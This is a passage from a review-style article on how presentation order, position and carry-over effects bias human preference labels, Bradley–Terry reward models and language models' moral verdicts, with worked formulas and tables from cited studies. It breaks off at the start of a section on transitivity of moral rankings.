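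The paper contains no data from annotators. Its evidence of psychological strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labeling, and it acknowledges that direct evidence from preference labeling is limited. Testing the main prediction would require records that AI companies keep private. The proposed pilot study would instead measure the emotional style of three successive versions of Tulu 3, an open model. This could show whether the measurements work, but not whether strained annotators caused any difference.

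The paper usefully calculates how strain on annotators shifts the average label. If annotators make a fraction *f* of labels under strain, and strain raises the probability of choosing a certain kind of response by δ, the average label shifts by *f*δ. With *f* = 20% and δ = 15 percentage points, that kind of response wins 53% of the time instead of 50%. Collecting more labels under the same conditions doesn't remove the shift, because it always goes in the same direction.

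Shared working conditions would also make annotators' judgments less independent. In another of the paper's examples, 1,000 annotators work in groups of 200, and the correlation between the judgments of people in the same group is 0.1. Their labels are then about as informative as those of 48 independent annotators, which would make the shift harder to measure precisely. All these inputs are illustrative, and nobody has measured the correlation among preference annotators.

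Even if Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk are right, some of what they describe would not be an order effect. Low pay and constant pressure might change an annotator's labels regardless of prompt order. Distressing prompts would produce an order effect only if the same pairs received different labels depending on whether those prompts came early or late in the session.

There seems to be little direct evidence about carry-over between successive preference labels. The experiments on moral cases give some reason to expect it, but their participants judged closely related stories one after another. Annotators usually move between unrelated prompts, and it is unclear how much a judgment about a cake recipe could influence the next one about a legal question. Carry-over seems more likely when a batch contains many prompts on the same sensitive subject.

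Some researchers take precautions anyway. *SIPO* (2025), a study of image-generating models, randomized which side each model's output appeared on and discarded responses from annotators who chose the same side almost every time. Annotators made 200 comparisons, with breaks to limit fatigue. The study also randomized the order of the comparisons, but by group rather than by person. If everyone in a group sees the same sequence, an earlier comparison could influence them all in the same way, and a majority vote within the group would not correct it.

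To measure carry-over, researchers would need to give annotators the same pairs in different random orders and check whether their choices depend on the pair they judged just before. Public datasets often don't allow this analysis because they don't reliably identify annotators and rarely record what each person saw earlier. Carry-over doesn't affect models that judge each pair in a separate prompt, because they have no access to their previous verdicts. But if a developer puts several comparisons into one conversation, the earlier ones could influence the later ones.

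## How position effects reach a reward model

Developers usually train reward models with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons. It gives each response a score, *r*, and assumes that the chance of one response beating another depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(response 1 wins) = σ(*r*₁ − *r*₂),

where σ is the logistic function from the previous section. Two responses with equal scores each win 50% of the time. A lead of 1 gives the better response a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of 2 gives it 88%.

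A reward model is a neural network that calculates a score from the text of a prompt and a response. Wang and colleagues trained one to minimize −log σ(*r*_chosen − *r*_rejected), which gets smaller as the preferred response's score rises above the other's. This formula has no term for position, so training treats every label as evidence about the two texts.

Davidson and Beaver (1977) extended the Bradley–Terry model to include the effect of order within a pair, much as a model of sports results might include home advantage. With a position term *d*, which does the same job as β in the previous section, the formula becomes

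P(first response wins) = σ(*r*_first − *r*_second + *d*).

A negative *d* favors the second position. If equally good responses win 52.5% of the time in first position and 47.5% in second, *d* is ln(52.5/47.5), or about 0.1. The gap in HelpSteer2-Preference is about this size, but its cause is unknown. A bias of *d* = 1 would produce a split of 73% to 27%.

Researchers can estimate *d* together with the scores if they know which response came first. *Studying Detection Rule Generation as a Unified Task* (2026) did this to rank methods of writing detection rules, and excluded the estimated position effect from the win rates it reported. Reward models normally leave *d* out, and the usual record of a chosen and a rejected response doesn't include the presentation order needed to estimate it.

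### Leaving position out of the model

Suppose raters compare responses from two language models, A and B, and *d* is positive, so raters favor the response shown first. If A's response always comes first, A wins with probability σ(*r*_A − *r*_B + *d*). A Bradley–Terry model without a position term can match this probability only by overestimating A's advantage, *r*_A − *r*_B, by exactly *d*.

Collecting more labels doesn't remove the position effect. Suppose A and B are equally good and *d* = 0.1. With 1,000 labels, A's estimated advantage is about 0.1 with a margin of error of 0.12, so a careful researcher would not conclude that A is better. With 100,000 labels, the estimate is still about 0.1 but the margin shrinks to about 0.012, so the same researcher would wrongly conclude that A is better.

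A reward model gets no information about which language model wrote a response, so it can only give the extra credit to features of the text. If A tends to begin its answers to moral questions with a warning and B doesn't, the reward model may learn to give warnings an extra 0.1. If nothing in the text distinguishes A's responses from B's, the reward model can't favor A's, and the position effect acts more like noise in the labels.

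If A comes first in only some of the pairs, its advantage is too large by roughly (2*w* − 1)*d*, where *w* is the share of pairs in which A comes first. This approximation holds when *d* is small and the responses are about equally good. At *w* = 60%, a fifth of the position effect remains. Such an imbalance can arise by accident, as it may have in HelpSteer2-Preference. If stronger models wrote more of the second responses there and annotators leaned toward the second position, the labels would exaggerate how much better those models were.

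When each response is equally likely to come first, neither A nor B gains an advantage, but the estimated difference between them is too small. Suppose A is better by 1 and the position effect *d* is also 1. A leads by 2 when it comes first and wins 88% of the time, but when it comes second the two are tied and it wins 50%. The average is 69%, less than the 73% A would win without a position effect, because the logistic curve flattens as the lead grows. Coming first therefore adds only 15 points to A's win rate, while coming second subtracts 23. A Bradley–Terry model without a position term converts 69% into a difference of 0.80 instead of 1.

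The table shows the difference that such a model would estimate with unlimited labels.

| How often A comes first | A and B equal, *d* = 0.1 | A and B equal, *d* = 1 | A better by 1, *d* = 0.1 | A better by 1, *d* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 0.10 | 1.00 | 1.10 | 2.00 |
| 60% of pairs | 0.02 | 0.19 | 1.02 | 0.99 |
| 50% of pairs | 0 | 0 | 0.998 | 0.80 |

The 0.99 in the middle row is nearly correct only because two errors cancel out. A gains from coming first more often, but the position effect also shrinks the estimated difference. The errors add up instead in an example from *OSCAR*, also with *d* = 1, where the better response comes first in only 40% of pairs and the fitted model estimates quality differences at about 53% of their true size. With balanced order, the figure would be about 80%.

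*OSCAR* shows that under balanced order, small differences in quality shrink to about 1 − *D*² of their true size, where *D* is the net position bias between equally good responses. A bias of 5 percentage points reduces them by only 0.25%, a bias of 46 points (*d* = 1) by 21%, and a bias of 80 points by 64%. Randomizing the order therefore makes a weak position effect almost harmless, but a strong one still hides much of the difference in quality.

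The order has to be balanced within each kind of comparison as well as overall. For example, half the prompts in a dataset might be moral questions, with a cautious response and a direct one in every pair. If the cautious response comes first on all the moral questions and second on everything else, it comes first exactly half the time. The reward model can still learn to overrate caution by *d* on moral questions and underrate it by *d* elsewhere, because its input includes the prompt.

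### From reward to behavior

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use a standard formula to show how an error in the reward would affect a language model trained on it. Training usually rewards high scores but applies a penalty of strength λ when the model moves away from its original behavior. Under ideal training, an error of Δ*r* in the reward difference between two responses multiplies the odds of writing one rather than the other by exp(Δ*r*/λ).

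Suppose the original model is equally likely to write a cautious or a direct response, and the two are equally good, but the reward model overrates the cautious one by 0.1. If λ = 1, the trained model writes the cautious response 52.5% of the time, which is how often the raters preferred it. If λ = 0.1, it does so 73% of the time. A bias that is barely noticeable in the labels can therefore have a large effect on behavior when the penalty is weak. This calculation assumes that training reaches the theoretical optimum, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say the size of the effect in real systems remains to be measured.

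Shrinkage matters less if it is uniform. If every reward difference is 80% of its true size, the ranking of responses stays the same and training behaves as if λ were 25% higher, which developers could offset by lowering λ. But position effects differ between tasks, as the previous section showed, so reward differences may shrink more on some prompts than on others. For example, if raters relied on position more when comparing answers to moral questions, the reward model would score good and bad moral answers too close together, and changing λ to correct this would also affect other prompts.

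These results follow mathematically from the Bradley–Terry model with a position term. *OSCAR* also tested the shrinkage rule on real verdicts from 18 model judges. It estimated each judge's position effect on one set of questions, then used another set to estimate the judge's response to quality with and without a position term. For the 15 judges with usable results, leaving out the term reduced the estimated response by an amount that closely matched the prediction (the correlation was 0.99 on a logarithmic scale). For Llama 4 Scout, the estimate was 0.36 without the term and 0.67 with it.

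Leaving out position can also change a ranking. On one of *OSCAR*'s datasets, the Bradley–Terry model ranked Claude v1 above GPT-4 without position, and accounting for position reversed their order. Human votes on the same responses also put GPT-4 first. These are good tests of the formula, but their models assign one score to each language model being ranked, whereas a neural reward model computes scores from text. Nobody seems to have trained two neural reward models on the same pairs labeled in different presentation orders and compared their scores.

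### Reading one response or two

A pointwise reward model, which scores each response separately, has no position effect of its own. Swapping the order of two responses doesn't change their scores, so it can't change which one the model prefers. *J1* (2025), which trained both pointwise and pairwise judges, notes that the pointwise ones are consistent by design, although they can give two responses the same score.

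A flip rate of zero is therefore no evidence that the training labels were free of position effects. If cautious responses usually came first and raters favored the first position, the reward model will overrate caution in both orders. A test that swaps the responses can't detect this, because the error now depends on what a response says rather than where it appears.

Other reward models read both responses together and output the probability that the first is better. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024) calls these models more expressive because they don't have to reduce each response to a single score. If the training data preserve the order that raters saw, such a model can also learn a position effect by fitting σ(*r*_first − *r*_second + *d*) directly, and will then favor the first position as the raters did.

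A reward model could also learn a position effect that no rater had. If a developer stores each pair with the preferred response first and trains the model on the pairs in that order, the model could make perfect predictions by always choosing the first response. *Understanding the performance gap* warns that its training formula could cause this kind of bias, so its training procedure randomizes the order.

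Pretraining is another possible cause. Xu, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF*, report that paired reward models often have a significant position bias because developers build them from pretrained language models. *Writing-Zero* (2025) describes one that tended to score the later response higher after initial fine-tuning, though reinforcement learning then moved its preference close to an even split. RRM-7B, whose accuracy collapsed when researchers reordered the pairs in a benchmark, also takes both responses as input. These results show that trained reward models can have position effects, but not that the models learned those effects from their raters.

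The effect of a bias toward the first response depends on what the reward model compares. Xu, Zuo and colleagues compare each new response with a fixed reference answer. If the new response always came second and the bias were the same for every response, the score difference between each new response and the reference would fall by the same amount, and the ranking of the new responses wouldn't change. If the reward model compared two new responses with each other, whichever came first would gain an unfair advantage. The bias may vary between responses, however, and Xu, Zuo and colleagues average the verdicts from both orders.

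### Carry-over from a fixed sequence

An earlier item can affect a label in the same way. In a hypothetical dataset, raters compare two responses to each moral dilemma, one advising the person to act and the other advising against it. All the raters see the dilemmas in the same order, with Switch immediately after Push. If they saw Switch by itself, 60% would prefer the response that recommends diverting the trolley, but only 50% prefer it after seeing Push.

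In Bradley–Terry terms, the response that recommends diverting should lead by 0.41, but the labels show no lead. Hiring ten times as many raters only makes the estimate of zero more precise, because every new rater has also just read Push. Randomizing which response comes first doesn't help either, because Push makes people less willing to recommend diverting the trolley whether that response comes first or second.

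The chance that a rater prefers the response in favor of diverting is σ(Δ + *c*), where Δ is that response's true lead and *c* is the carry-over term. Here Δ is 0.41 and *c* is −0.41, but a true lead of 0 with no carry-over would produce the same labels. Because *c* never changes, these possibilities can't be distinguished from the data unless some raters see Switch first or after an unrelated case.

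Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, prove a similar result for model judges that prefer elaborate answers. If each answer has its own unknown quality and a fixed level of elaboration, comparisons reveal only the sum of its quality and the bonus for elaboration. In 48 sets of real verdicts, every way of dividing that sum fit the data equally well, even with 26 times as many comparisons. The researchers could estimate the position effect because the same pair appeared in both orders. Carry-over from a fixed sequence resembles the bonus for elaboration because it stays attached to the item.

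A reward model trained on the hypothetical dataset would learn that raters were evenly divided over diverting the trolley, but not that they had just read Push. It might apply the same even split to similar dilemmas. A language model trained with it could then become less likely to recommend sacrificing one person to save several, even in conversations that never mention Push.

*Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2017) found evidence that carry-over survives averaging when workers rate items in the same order. At least 15 reliable workers rated each batch of 100 machine translations in the same order. Translations received higher ratings after a good translation than after a bad one, by 0.18 standard deviations with one worker per translation and by 0.12 with the average of 15 workers. If each worker had seen a separate random order, any one preceding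 translation would have affected only one of the 15 ratings, and its effect on the average would have been about 0.01.

The direction of carry-over varied. In two other datasets, workers chose between two labels and were somewhat less likely to repeat the one they had just given. None of the datasets contained preference labels, and comparing two responses may partly protect against carry-over, as the previous section explained.

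Mathur and colleagues expected little effect on the ranking of translation systems, because each system's output followed good and bad translations at random. They were more worried about training automatic metrics on the scores of individual translations, which remained biased. A reward model also learns from individual items, but many carry-over effects may cancel out if it learns from thousands of items presented in an order unrelated to their content. That is much less likely if the dataset groups prompts by subject or contains only a few trolley cases, always presented in the same order.

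The closest test of whether labeling order affects a trained model comes from hate speech detection. In *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023), Kern, Eckman and colleagues had people label the same 3,000 tweets under five arrangements. In two of these, annotators answered one question about hate speech and another about offensive language, and only the order of the questions differed. The researchers then trained classifiers on each set of labels using BERT, an older language model.

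Classifiers trained on labels from people who answered the hate speech question first identified hate speech with 70.4% accuracy, giving equal weight to hateful and other tweets, compared with 68.1% when that question came second. For offensive language, accuracy was 80.2% when that question came first and 79.2% when it came second. The figures are averages over ten training runs, but each arrangement had its own group of about 180 annotators, so differences between the groups could explain part of these small gaps. These results concern the order of questions within each tweet, not carry-over from one tweet to the next.

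In *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2024) used the same labels to study tweet order. Annotators were about 4.5 percentage points less likely to call the fiftieth tweet in a batch offensive than the first, and 2.8 points less likely to call it hateful. All 15 annotators of a batch saw its tweets in the same order, so averaging their labels would not remove the shift for a tweet near the end. Beck and colleagues suggest fatigue or boredom as a possible cause, but say the fixed order limits their ability to rule out other explanations, such as contrast with earlier tweets. They did not train models to see whether the shift affected predictions.

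## Answer order and wording in language models' moral verdicts

Changing only the layout of the answer choices can change a language model's moral verdict. One example comes from tests based on the Moral Machine, an experiment in which people decided whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. In *The moral machine experiment on large language models*, Takemoto (2024) gave models similar choices. Each prompt described two outcomes, such as the car killing three pedestrians or hitting a barrier and killing three passengers, labeled them "Case 1" and "Case 2", and asked which was better. Takemoto used many such answers to estimate how much weight each model gave to attributes such as the number of lives, species, age and gender.

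In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) reproduced the results for Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, and then replaced the labels with "(A)" and "(B)". With the new labels, the model almost always picked (B) or declined to choose. A model that always picks the second outcome, regardless of who lives or dies, should show no preferences. But Takemoto's method still yielded strong preferences, and they were nearly the reverse of the original ones.

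The cause was an imbalance in the scenarios. Choosing Case 1 spared the larger group in 75% of the scenarios where group sizes differed. It also spared pets rather than humans, old people rather than young, and men rather than women in about 75% of the scenarios that compared them. A model that always chose the first case would therefore seem to favor large groups, pets and men, and one that always chose the second would seem to have the opposite preferences.

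Oh and Demberg then generated balanced scenarios and tested eight models. Two versions of OLMo, an open model, chose Case 2 in 99% and 96% of scenarios, and most of their apparent preferences were now close to zero. Larger models such as Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4 had clearer preferences, though many differed from those Takemoto had reported. Balancing the scenarios kept a tendency to choose one position from looking like a moral preference, but didn't remove it. GPT-4 still chose Case 2 59% of the time and Case 1 33%.

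They changed the prompts for four of the models to see how often individual choices depended on layout. The table shows how often the models then chose a different outcome.

| Change to the prompt | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels swap, outcomes stay in place | 65% | 10% | 39% | 37% |
| Outcomes swap, labels stay in place | 52% | 78% | 43% | 19% |
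| "(A)" and "(B)" replace "Case 1" and "Case 2" | 53% | 38% | 36% | 20% |

Oh and Demberg attribute Mistral's results to a preference for a particular label. But a model that always chose "Case 2" would switch outcomes in both of the first two tests, while one that always chose the second outcome on the page would switch only in the second test, which is much closer to what Mistral did. Llama 3.1 70B had the opposite pattern. Its preferences for a label and a position may have partly canceled out when both moved together, or putting "Case 2" before "Case 1" may have disrupted its answers. Either way, simply swapping the outcomes, the usual test for an order effect, would have underestimated how much layout affected this model.

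Across 16 versions of the prompt, Llama 3.1 70B made the same choice every time in 12.6% of scenarios, and the other three models did so in at most 1.3%. Some of the changes in choice between versions were probably due to chance.

Oh and Demberg conclude that the models lack the capacity for moral reasoning in dilemmas. A news release, Scimex's *Chatbots make inconsistent moral judgements*, adds that the models' behavior is fundamentally different from that of humans with moral values. Both claims go further than the data. Llama 3.1 70B was most consistent when the choice was between more and fewer lives or between humans and pets, so its answers did depend partly on content. And order changes people's moral verdicts too, though nobody gave people these 16 versions for comparison. (The next section covers whether paired choices like these form a stable ranking.)

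### "Yes or No" and "No or Yes"

Himmelreich made a smaller change, from "Yes or No" to "No or Yes", in prompts to four OpenAI models. The prompts named the trolley problem (Switch) and the footbridge dilemma (Push) without describing them, and asked "Should I pull the lever?" or the equivalent question about pushing. Each model answered each version 100 times. In each table cell, the first figure is for "Yes or No" and the second is for "No or Yes".

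| Case and model | "Yes" | "No" | Refusal or no clear answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch, GPT-4o | 14%, 14% | 17%, 14% | 69%, 72% |
| Switch, GPT-4o-mini | 100%, 88% | 0%, 12% | 0%, 0% |
| Switch, o3-mini | 100%, 100% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |
| Switch, o3 | 86%, 94% | 0%, 0% | 14%, 6% |
| Push, GPT-4o | 0%, 0% | 97%, 100% | 3%, 0% |
| Push, GPT-4o-mini | 7%, 0% | 93%, 100% | 0%, 0% |
| Push, o3-mini | 2%, 2% | 12%, 46% | 86%, 52% |
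| Push, o3 | 5%, 6% | 40%, 66% | 55%, 28% |

In both cases, GPT-4o-mini answered "no" more often when "no" came first. If order had no effect, a change at least as large as the 12-point one in Switch would occur about 1 time in 3,000 (Fisher's exact test).

For o3 and o3-mini, the two models that reason before answering, order mainly affected whether they answered the question about Push. With "no" first, they refused to answer much less often and answered "no" much more often, while "yes" stayed rare. Measuring only how often they approved of pushing would have missed this effect. GPT-4o's answers to Switch hardly changed with order, but in both orders most of them weren't verdicts.

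Order made little difference when Himmelreich described the trolley problem in full instead of just naming it. All four models then answered "yes" at least 94% of the time in both orders.

Another version of the question was "Should I NOT pull the lever?", with the answers "Yes, don't pull the lever" and "No, pull the lever". A model that favors pulling the lever should now answer "no", and o3 and o3-mini never answered "yes". GPT-4o-mini answered "yes" 91% of the time, so it recommended pulling the lever in response to one question and not pulling it in response to the other. Its answers about Push show that it did not answer "yes" to everything. But "yes" came first in both of these lever questions, so the contradiction alone doesn't show whether the word or its position led to its answers.

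### The yes-no bias

Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) reported a similar inconsistency in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*. They asked models two opposite questions about the same moral choice, such as whether the model approves of an action and whether it opposes it. According to Huang's summary, models answered "yes" to both or "no" to both far more often than people did. The models gave the same answers when the researchers repeated the questions, so random variation doesn't explain the inconsistency.

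This pattern, called the yes-no bias, can make a single yes-or-no question a poor guide to a model's moral view, because the opposite question might produce the opposite verdict.

A model that answers "no" to both questions could be favoring the verdict that rejects the proposal, the word "no" itself, or the answer that usually comes second, as in "yes or no". Huang designed an experiment to separate these explanations, using 20 dilemmas, mostly from Cheung and colleagues' materials, on subjects such as sacrificing some people to save others, redistributing wealth and assisted dying. In each dilemma, one option breaks a moral rule or causes harm for the greater good, and the other follows the rule.

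The experiment tested ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, most of them at several settings for how much they reasoned before answering. It ran 1.35 million trials across 23 combinations of model and setting. Every trial was a separate request, so no trial could affect another. The main results use 18 dilemmas and leave out two about veterinary care, which some models refused to answer.

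### Separating the word from its position

Huang asked about each dilemma in four ways, combining either "Do you approve?" or "Do you oppose?" with an instruction to answer either "yes or no" or "no or yes". A model that treats the two questions as opposites should say "yes" exactly half the time under each answer order, whatever its view of the dilemma.

The measure of bias is the share of "yes" answers minus the share of "no" answers, averaged over the two questions. It runs from −1 (always "no") to +1 (always "yes"). If *d*₁ is the result when "yes" comes first and *d*₂ the result when "no" does, then

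word effect = (*d*₁ + *d*₂)/2, and position effect = (*d*₁ − *d*₂)/2.

The word effect is what remains after averaging over the two orders, and the position effect is the part that changes sign when the order switches. They add up to *d*₁, the bias that a test using only the order "yes or no" would measure. The first three rows of the table show hypothetical models, and the last shows Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning.

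| Model | "Yes" first (*d*₁) | "No" first (*d*₂) | Word effect | Position effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers the two questions consistently | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always says "no" | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Always picks the second word | −1 | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.91 | −0.48 | −0.70 | −0.21 |

A bias of −0.91 means that Sonnet 4.5 said "no" about 95% of the time when "yes" came first. It still said "no" about 74% of the time when "no" came first, so it leaned strongly toward the word "no" and less strongly toward the second position. Both effects favor "no" when the order is "yes or no", but the position effect favors "yes" when the order is reversed. Reversing the order would therefore reduce the bias by about half but leave most of the word effect.

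Huang based these figures only on sets of trials in which all four versions produced a readable answer, which for Sonnet 4.5 was 43% of the planned sets.

Saying "no" to both questions can be consistent, since someone without a view might neither approve nor oppose. But a neutral model should also reject both questions when "A" and "B" stand for "yes" and "no". In that format, Sonnet 4.5 showed almost no tendency to reject what the question proposed. It leaned toward "B" instead (by 0.40, with usable data from 11 dilemmas), whichever answer "B" stood for.

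The direction of the position effect differed between models. Claude models with a sizable effect leaned toward the second word, while both Google models leaned slightly toward the first. The direction sometimes changed when the same model answered with different labels, so a correction measured in one format might worsen the effect in another.

### A pull toward the affirmative verdict

Huang used letters to separate the word "yes" from the verdict it expresses. Reversing the print order can't do this, because "yes" always affirms what the question proposes. Some prompts told the model to answer "A" for yes or "B" for no, and others swapped the letters. The two questions, two letter meanings and two print orders make eight versions. Across them, each letter and each position stands for "yes" and "no" equally often. If a model still affirms more often than it rejects, a bias toward one letter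 or position can't be the reason.

GPT-5.6-Luna, an OpenAI model, favored the affirmative verdict more than any other model tested. Without reasoning, its pull toward that verdict was +0.42, meaning it affirmed about 71% of the time instead of 50%. It often affirmed both that it approved of an action and that it opposed the same action. The pull also appeared with four other pairs of labels and at all three reasoning settings, ranging from +0.16 to +0.42.

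The ordinary test did not detect this. On the yes-or-no questions, Luna's overall bias was −0.08 and its word effect was −0.03, neither clearly different from zero. A developer who swapped "approve" for "oppose" and counterbalanced the print order would have considered Luna one of the most consistent models and Sonnet 4.5 the least consistent.

The contrast is puzzling because "yes" is also the affirmative answer in the ordinary questions, so a general bias toward affirming should have produced a word effect there. Luna may also have had a bias toward the word "no" that canceled it out, or the bias toward affirming may arise only when the model has to convert its answer into a letter or symbol. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right.

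The result also depends on how the questions are worded. In a follow-up, Huang replaced "approve" and "oppose" with a pair of questions closer to Cheung and colleagues' version, one about each course of action. Luna's pull toward affirming fell from +0.42 to +0.13, with a 95% confidence interval that included zero, but Luna's word effect on the yes-or-no questions grew from −0.03 to −0.29. Sonnet 4.5's overall bias grew slightly, from −0.91 to −0.96. The +0.42 figure therefore applies to one kind of question and doesn't show that Luna has a fixed tendency to agree.

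Every model had at least one measurable bias at every reasoning setting. But Huang calculated many confidence intervals, and some would exclude zero by chance. With a correction for this and with very small effects left out, 20 of the 23 combinations of model and reasoning setting still had at least one bias.

### Close dilemmas

As with preference labels, these biases matter most when the choice is close. Huang describes this with a formula much like the one in *OSCAR*. If θ is how strongly a model favors the greater-good option, the probability that it chooses that option is

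σ((θ + *m*)/*s*) when the format favors it, and σ((θ − *m*)/*s*) when the format works against it.

Here *m* is the strength of the bias, and *s* is how gradually the model's answers change as θ rises. When *s* is small, even a slight preference makes the model's answer nearly certain.

An evaluator who used only easy dilemmas would hardly notice even a strong bias.

A small measured bias can therefore have different explanations. GPT-5.4-mini without reasoning showed almost no word or position effect even though it was close to undecided on 17 of the 18 dilemmas, which is fairly good evidence that it resists both. Gemini 3 Flash also showed small effects, but it was close to undecided on only three of them, so the test was unlikely to reveal a bias.

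Huang tested the formula by using it to predict Claude Haiku 4.5's answers to ten new dilemmas. The predicted word effect was −0.44 (actual −0.49), and the predicted position effect was −0.37 (actual −0.32). But the formula predicted individual dilemmas poorly, and the average from the original dilemmas predicted the position effect better than the formula did.

### The effect of reasoning

Reasoning before answering reduced the largest word and position effects, but it didn't remove every bias. The table compares three models without reasoning and at the highest reasoning setting tested for each. Negative numbers mean a pull toward "no", the second position or the rejecting verdict. The overall bias is for questions with "yes" first. Its two parts don't always add up exactly because of rounding.

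| Model and setting | Overall yes-no bias | Word | Position | Affirmative verdict (letters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, no reasoning | −0.91 | −0.70 | −0.21 | +0.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, reasoning | −0.22 | −0.15 | −0.07 | −0.09 |
| Claude Opus 5, no reasoning | −0.32 | −0.23 | −0.09 | +0.05 |
| Claude Opus 5, reasoning | −0.04 | −0.06 | +0.02 | −0.02 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna, no reasoning | −0.08 | −0.03 | −0.05 | +0.42 |
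| GPT-5.6-Luna, reasoning | −0.09 | −0.02 | −0.08 | +0.22 |

With reasoning, Luna's overall bias hardly changed, although its pull toward affirming fell by about half. An evaluator who looked only at the overall figure would have missed this change. In Claude Sonnet 4.6, maximum reasoning nearly eliminated the position effect (from −0.13 to −0.02) but left the word effect about the same. GPT-5.4-mini's bias rose from +0.01 to +0.19 with a little reasoning, then fell to +0.11 with more.

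At the low reasoning setting, Claude Sonnet 5 did no reasoning on 99.1% of requests, and Luna did none on 60.5%. The "no reasoning" and "low reasoning" conditions can therefore be effectively the same.

The effects can also change over time, as GPT-4o's answers did in Himmelreich's study. Huang sent matching prompts to Sonnet 4.6, with reasoning turned off, in June and August 2026. A measure of the model's order effect shrank by about half, from −0.18 to −0.09, while its yes-no bias stayed at −0.27. The model's name had not changed, and the cause is unknown.

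### Ratings and free-text decisions

The model's stance, θ, can't be estimated from yes-or-no answers, because those would contain the biases the experiment is meant to measure. Huang instead had the models rate how acceptable each course of action was. The 24 versions of the request varied the scale (0 to 10 or 0 to 100), which end of the scale meant "acceptable", the wording and the course to rate. The stance is the average rating of the greater-good option minus that of the alternative, on a scale from −1 to +1.

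The ratings also depended on format, but less. Estimates of the same stance typically differed between versions by 0.10 to 0.21, depending on the model, while the yes-no bias reached 0.91. Most of the variation between versions came from the format. For the typical model, chance differences between repeats of the same request accounted for about 10% of it.

In a third method, the models wrote in their own words what they would do, and two other models, from different companies, independently classified each decision. Both classifiers found a clear decision in 97.5% of 23,035 responses. They agreed on 99.3% of the responses they both classified, and disagreed only about whether a response contained a decision, never about which course of action it chose. Reversing the order of the options in the classifiers' instructions changed none of 2,257 verdicts.

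The free-text decisions matched the ratings fairly well, with a median correlation across dilemmas of 0.87. They matched the yes-or-no answers equally well once Huang had averaged those over the opposing questions and both print orders. So even models with a strong yes-no bias seem fairly consistent about which dilemmas favor the greater-good option. However, the correlations only show that the methods put the dilemmas in a similar order. They would stay high even if one method made a model look more willing to break moral rules by the same amount in every dilemma, so the methods could still give different results in close cases.

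Asking a model to answer in free text avoids printed answer choices, but the prompt still describes the two courses of action in some order. The model may also answer differently when asked what it would do than when asked what is permissible.

### Verdict first or explanation first

Developers often ask a model for both a verdict and an explanation, and the order in which the model writes them could affect the verdict. A language model writes one piece of text at a time, and each piece depends on what came before, so the considerations an explanation happens to mention can influence the verdict only if the explanation comes first. A resulting change in the verdict isn't an order effect in the strict sense, because it comes from the order in which the model writes, not the order in which it reads the material.

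In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) had four models judge posts from r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The models decided whether the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one was at fault. For 100 unaltered posts, the researchers compared verdicts given before the explanation with verdicts given after it. They also measured chance variation by running the verdict-first prompt three times on 2,939 posts.

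| Model | Verdict changed when the explanation came first | Three identical requests didn't all give the same verdict |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 21% | 3.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 13% | 6.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 27% | 13.4% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 30% | 9.8% |
| All four | 22.8% | 8.3% |

The two columns aren't directly comparable. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva chose the 100 posts so that GPT-4.1's verdicts were evenly divided among the four answers. In the larger set, more than half of the verdicts were that the other party was to blame, which was the most stable answer. So the 100 posts probably included more borderline conflicts, on which chance alone would change more verdicts than the right-hand column suggests. On the other hand, three requests are more likely than two to produce differing verdicts. The gap for GPT-4.1 is large enough that the prompt format probably made a difference, but the size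 of the effect is uncertain.

The effect may not be specific to putting the explanation first. Moving the same instructions from the user's message to the system prompt, a separate place for a developer's instructions, changed 22.5% of verdicts, almost exactly as many as putting the explanation first did. Models also blamed everyone or no one somewhat more often when they explained themselves first than when they gave the verdict first (20.5% of verdicts against 15.2%), perhaps because writing an explanation brings up points in favor of both sides. Most of these conflicts have no agreed correct verdict, so the change doesn't show that either order produces better judgments.

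Verdicts remained unstable even when models reasoned before answering. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested four reasoning models, including o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, on a larger sample of 1,200 original and edited posts, and the verdicts flipped 19.4% of the time overall. Three of the models showed their reasoning, and they sometimes rechecked their conclusion or considered another interpretation. When a model did this with all three prompt formats, its verdicts on the post agreed across formats only 37.9% of the time, compared with 76.2% when it never did. Rechecking probably didn't cause the instability, since different models tended to recheck on the same posts, which suggests that they did so when the conflict was hard to judge.

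## Whether paired moral choices form a stable ranking

Researchers often combine many paired choices into a ranking of what a model values, as Takemoto did with self-driving car dilemmas. If the order of the options affects the choices, it can also affect the ranking, or whether the choices form a consistent ranking at all.

A ranking requires transitivity. Suppose a model judges cruelty worse than disloyalty, and disloyalty worse than cheating. To be transitive, it must also judge cruelty worse than cheating. If it judges cheating worse than cruelty, the three choices form a cycle, and no list from worst to least bad can match all of them. We could still report each choice, but we couldn't say which of the three the model considers worst. Transitivity alone doesn't show that a model weighs moral values, since a model that always chose the alphabetically first word would also be transitive.

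### Three tests of transitivity

Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, tested five models on one-sentence descriptions of violations of seven moral principles: authority, emotional care, physical care, fairness, liberty, loyalty and sanctity. For example, a woman throws her cat across the room, a marathon runner takes a shortcut to win, and an employee jokes with competitors about how badly his company did. The models saw two violations at a time, labeled 1 and 2, and chose which was morally worse.

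Seven principles make 21 pairs. The researchers used different violations at each of six levels of severity and presented every pair in both orders. Each model therefore produced 12 sets of 21 choices, for a total of 60 sets across all models.

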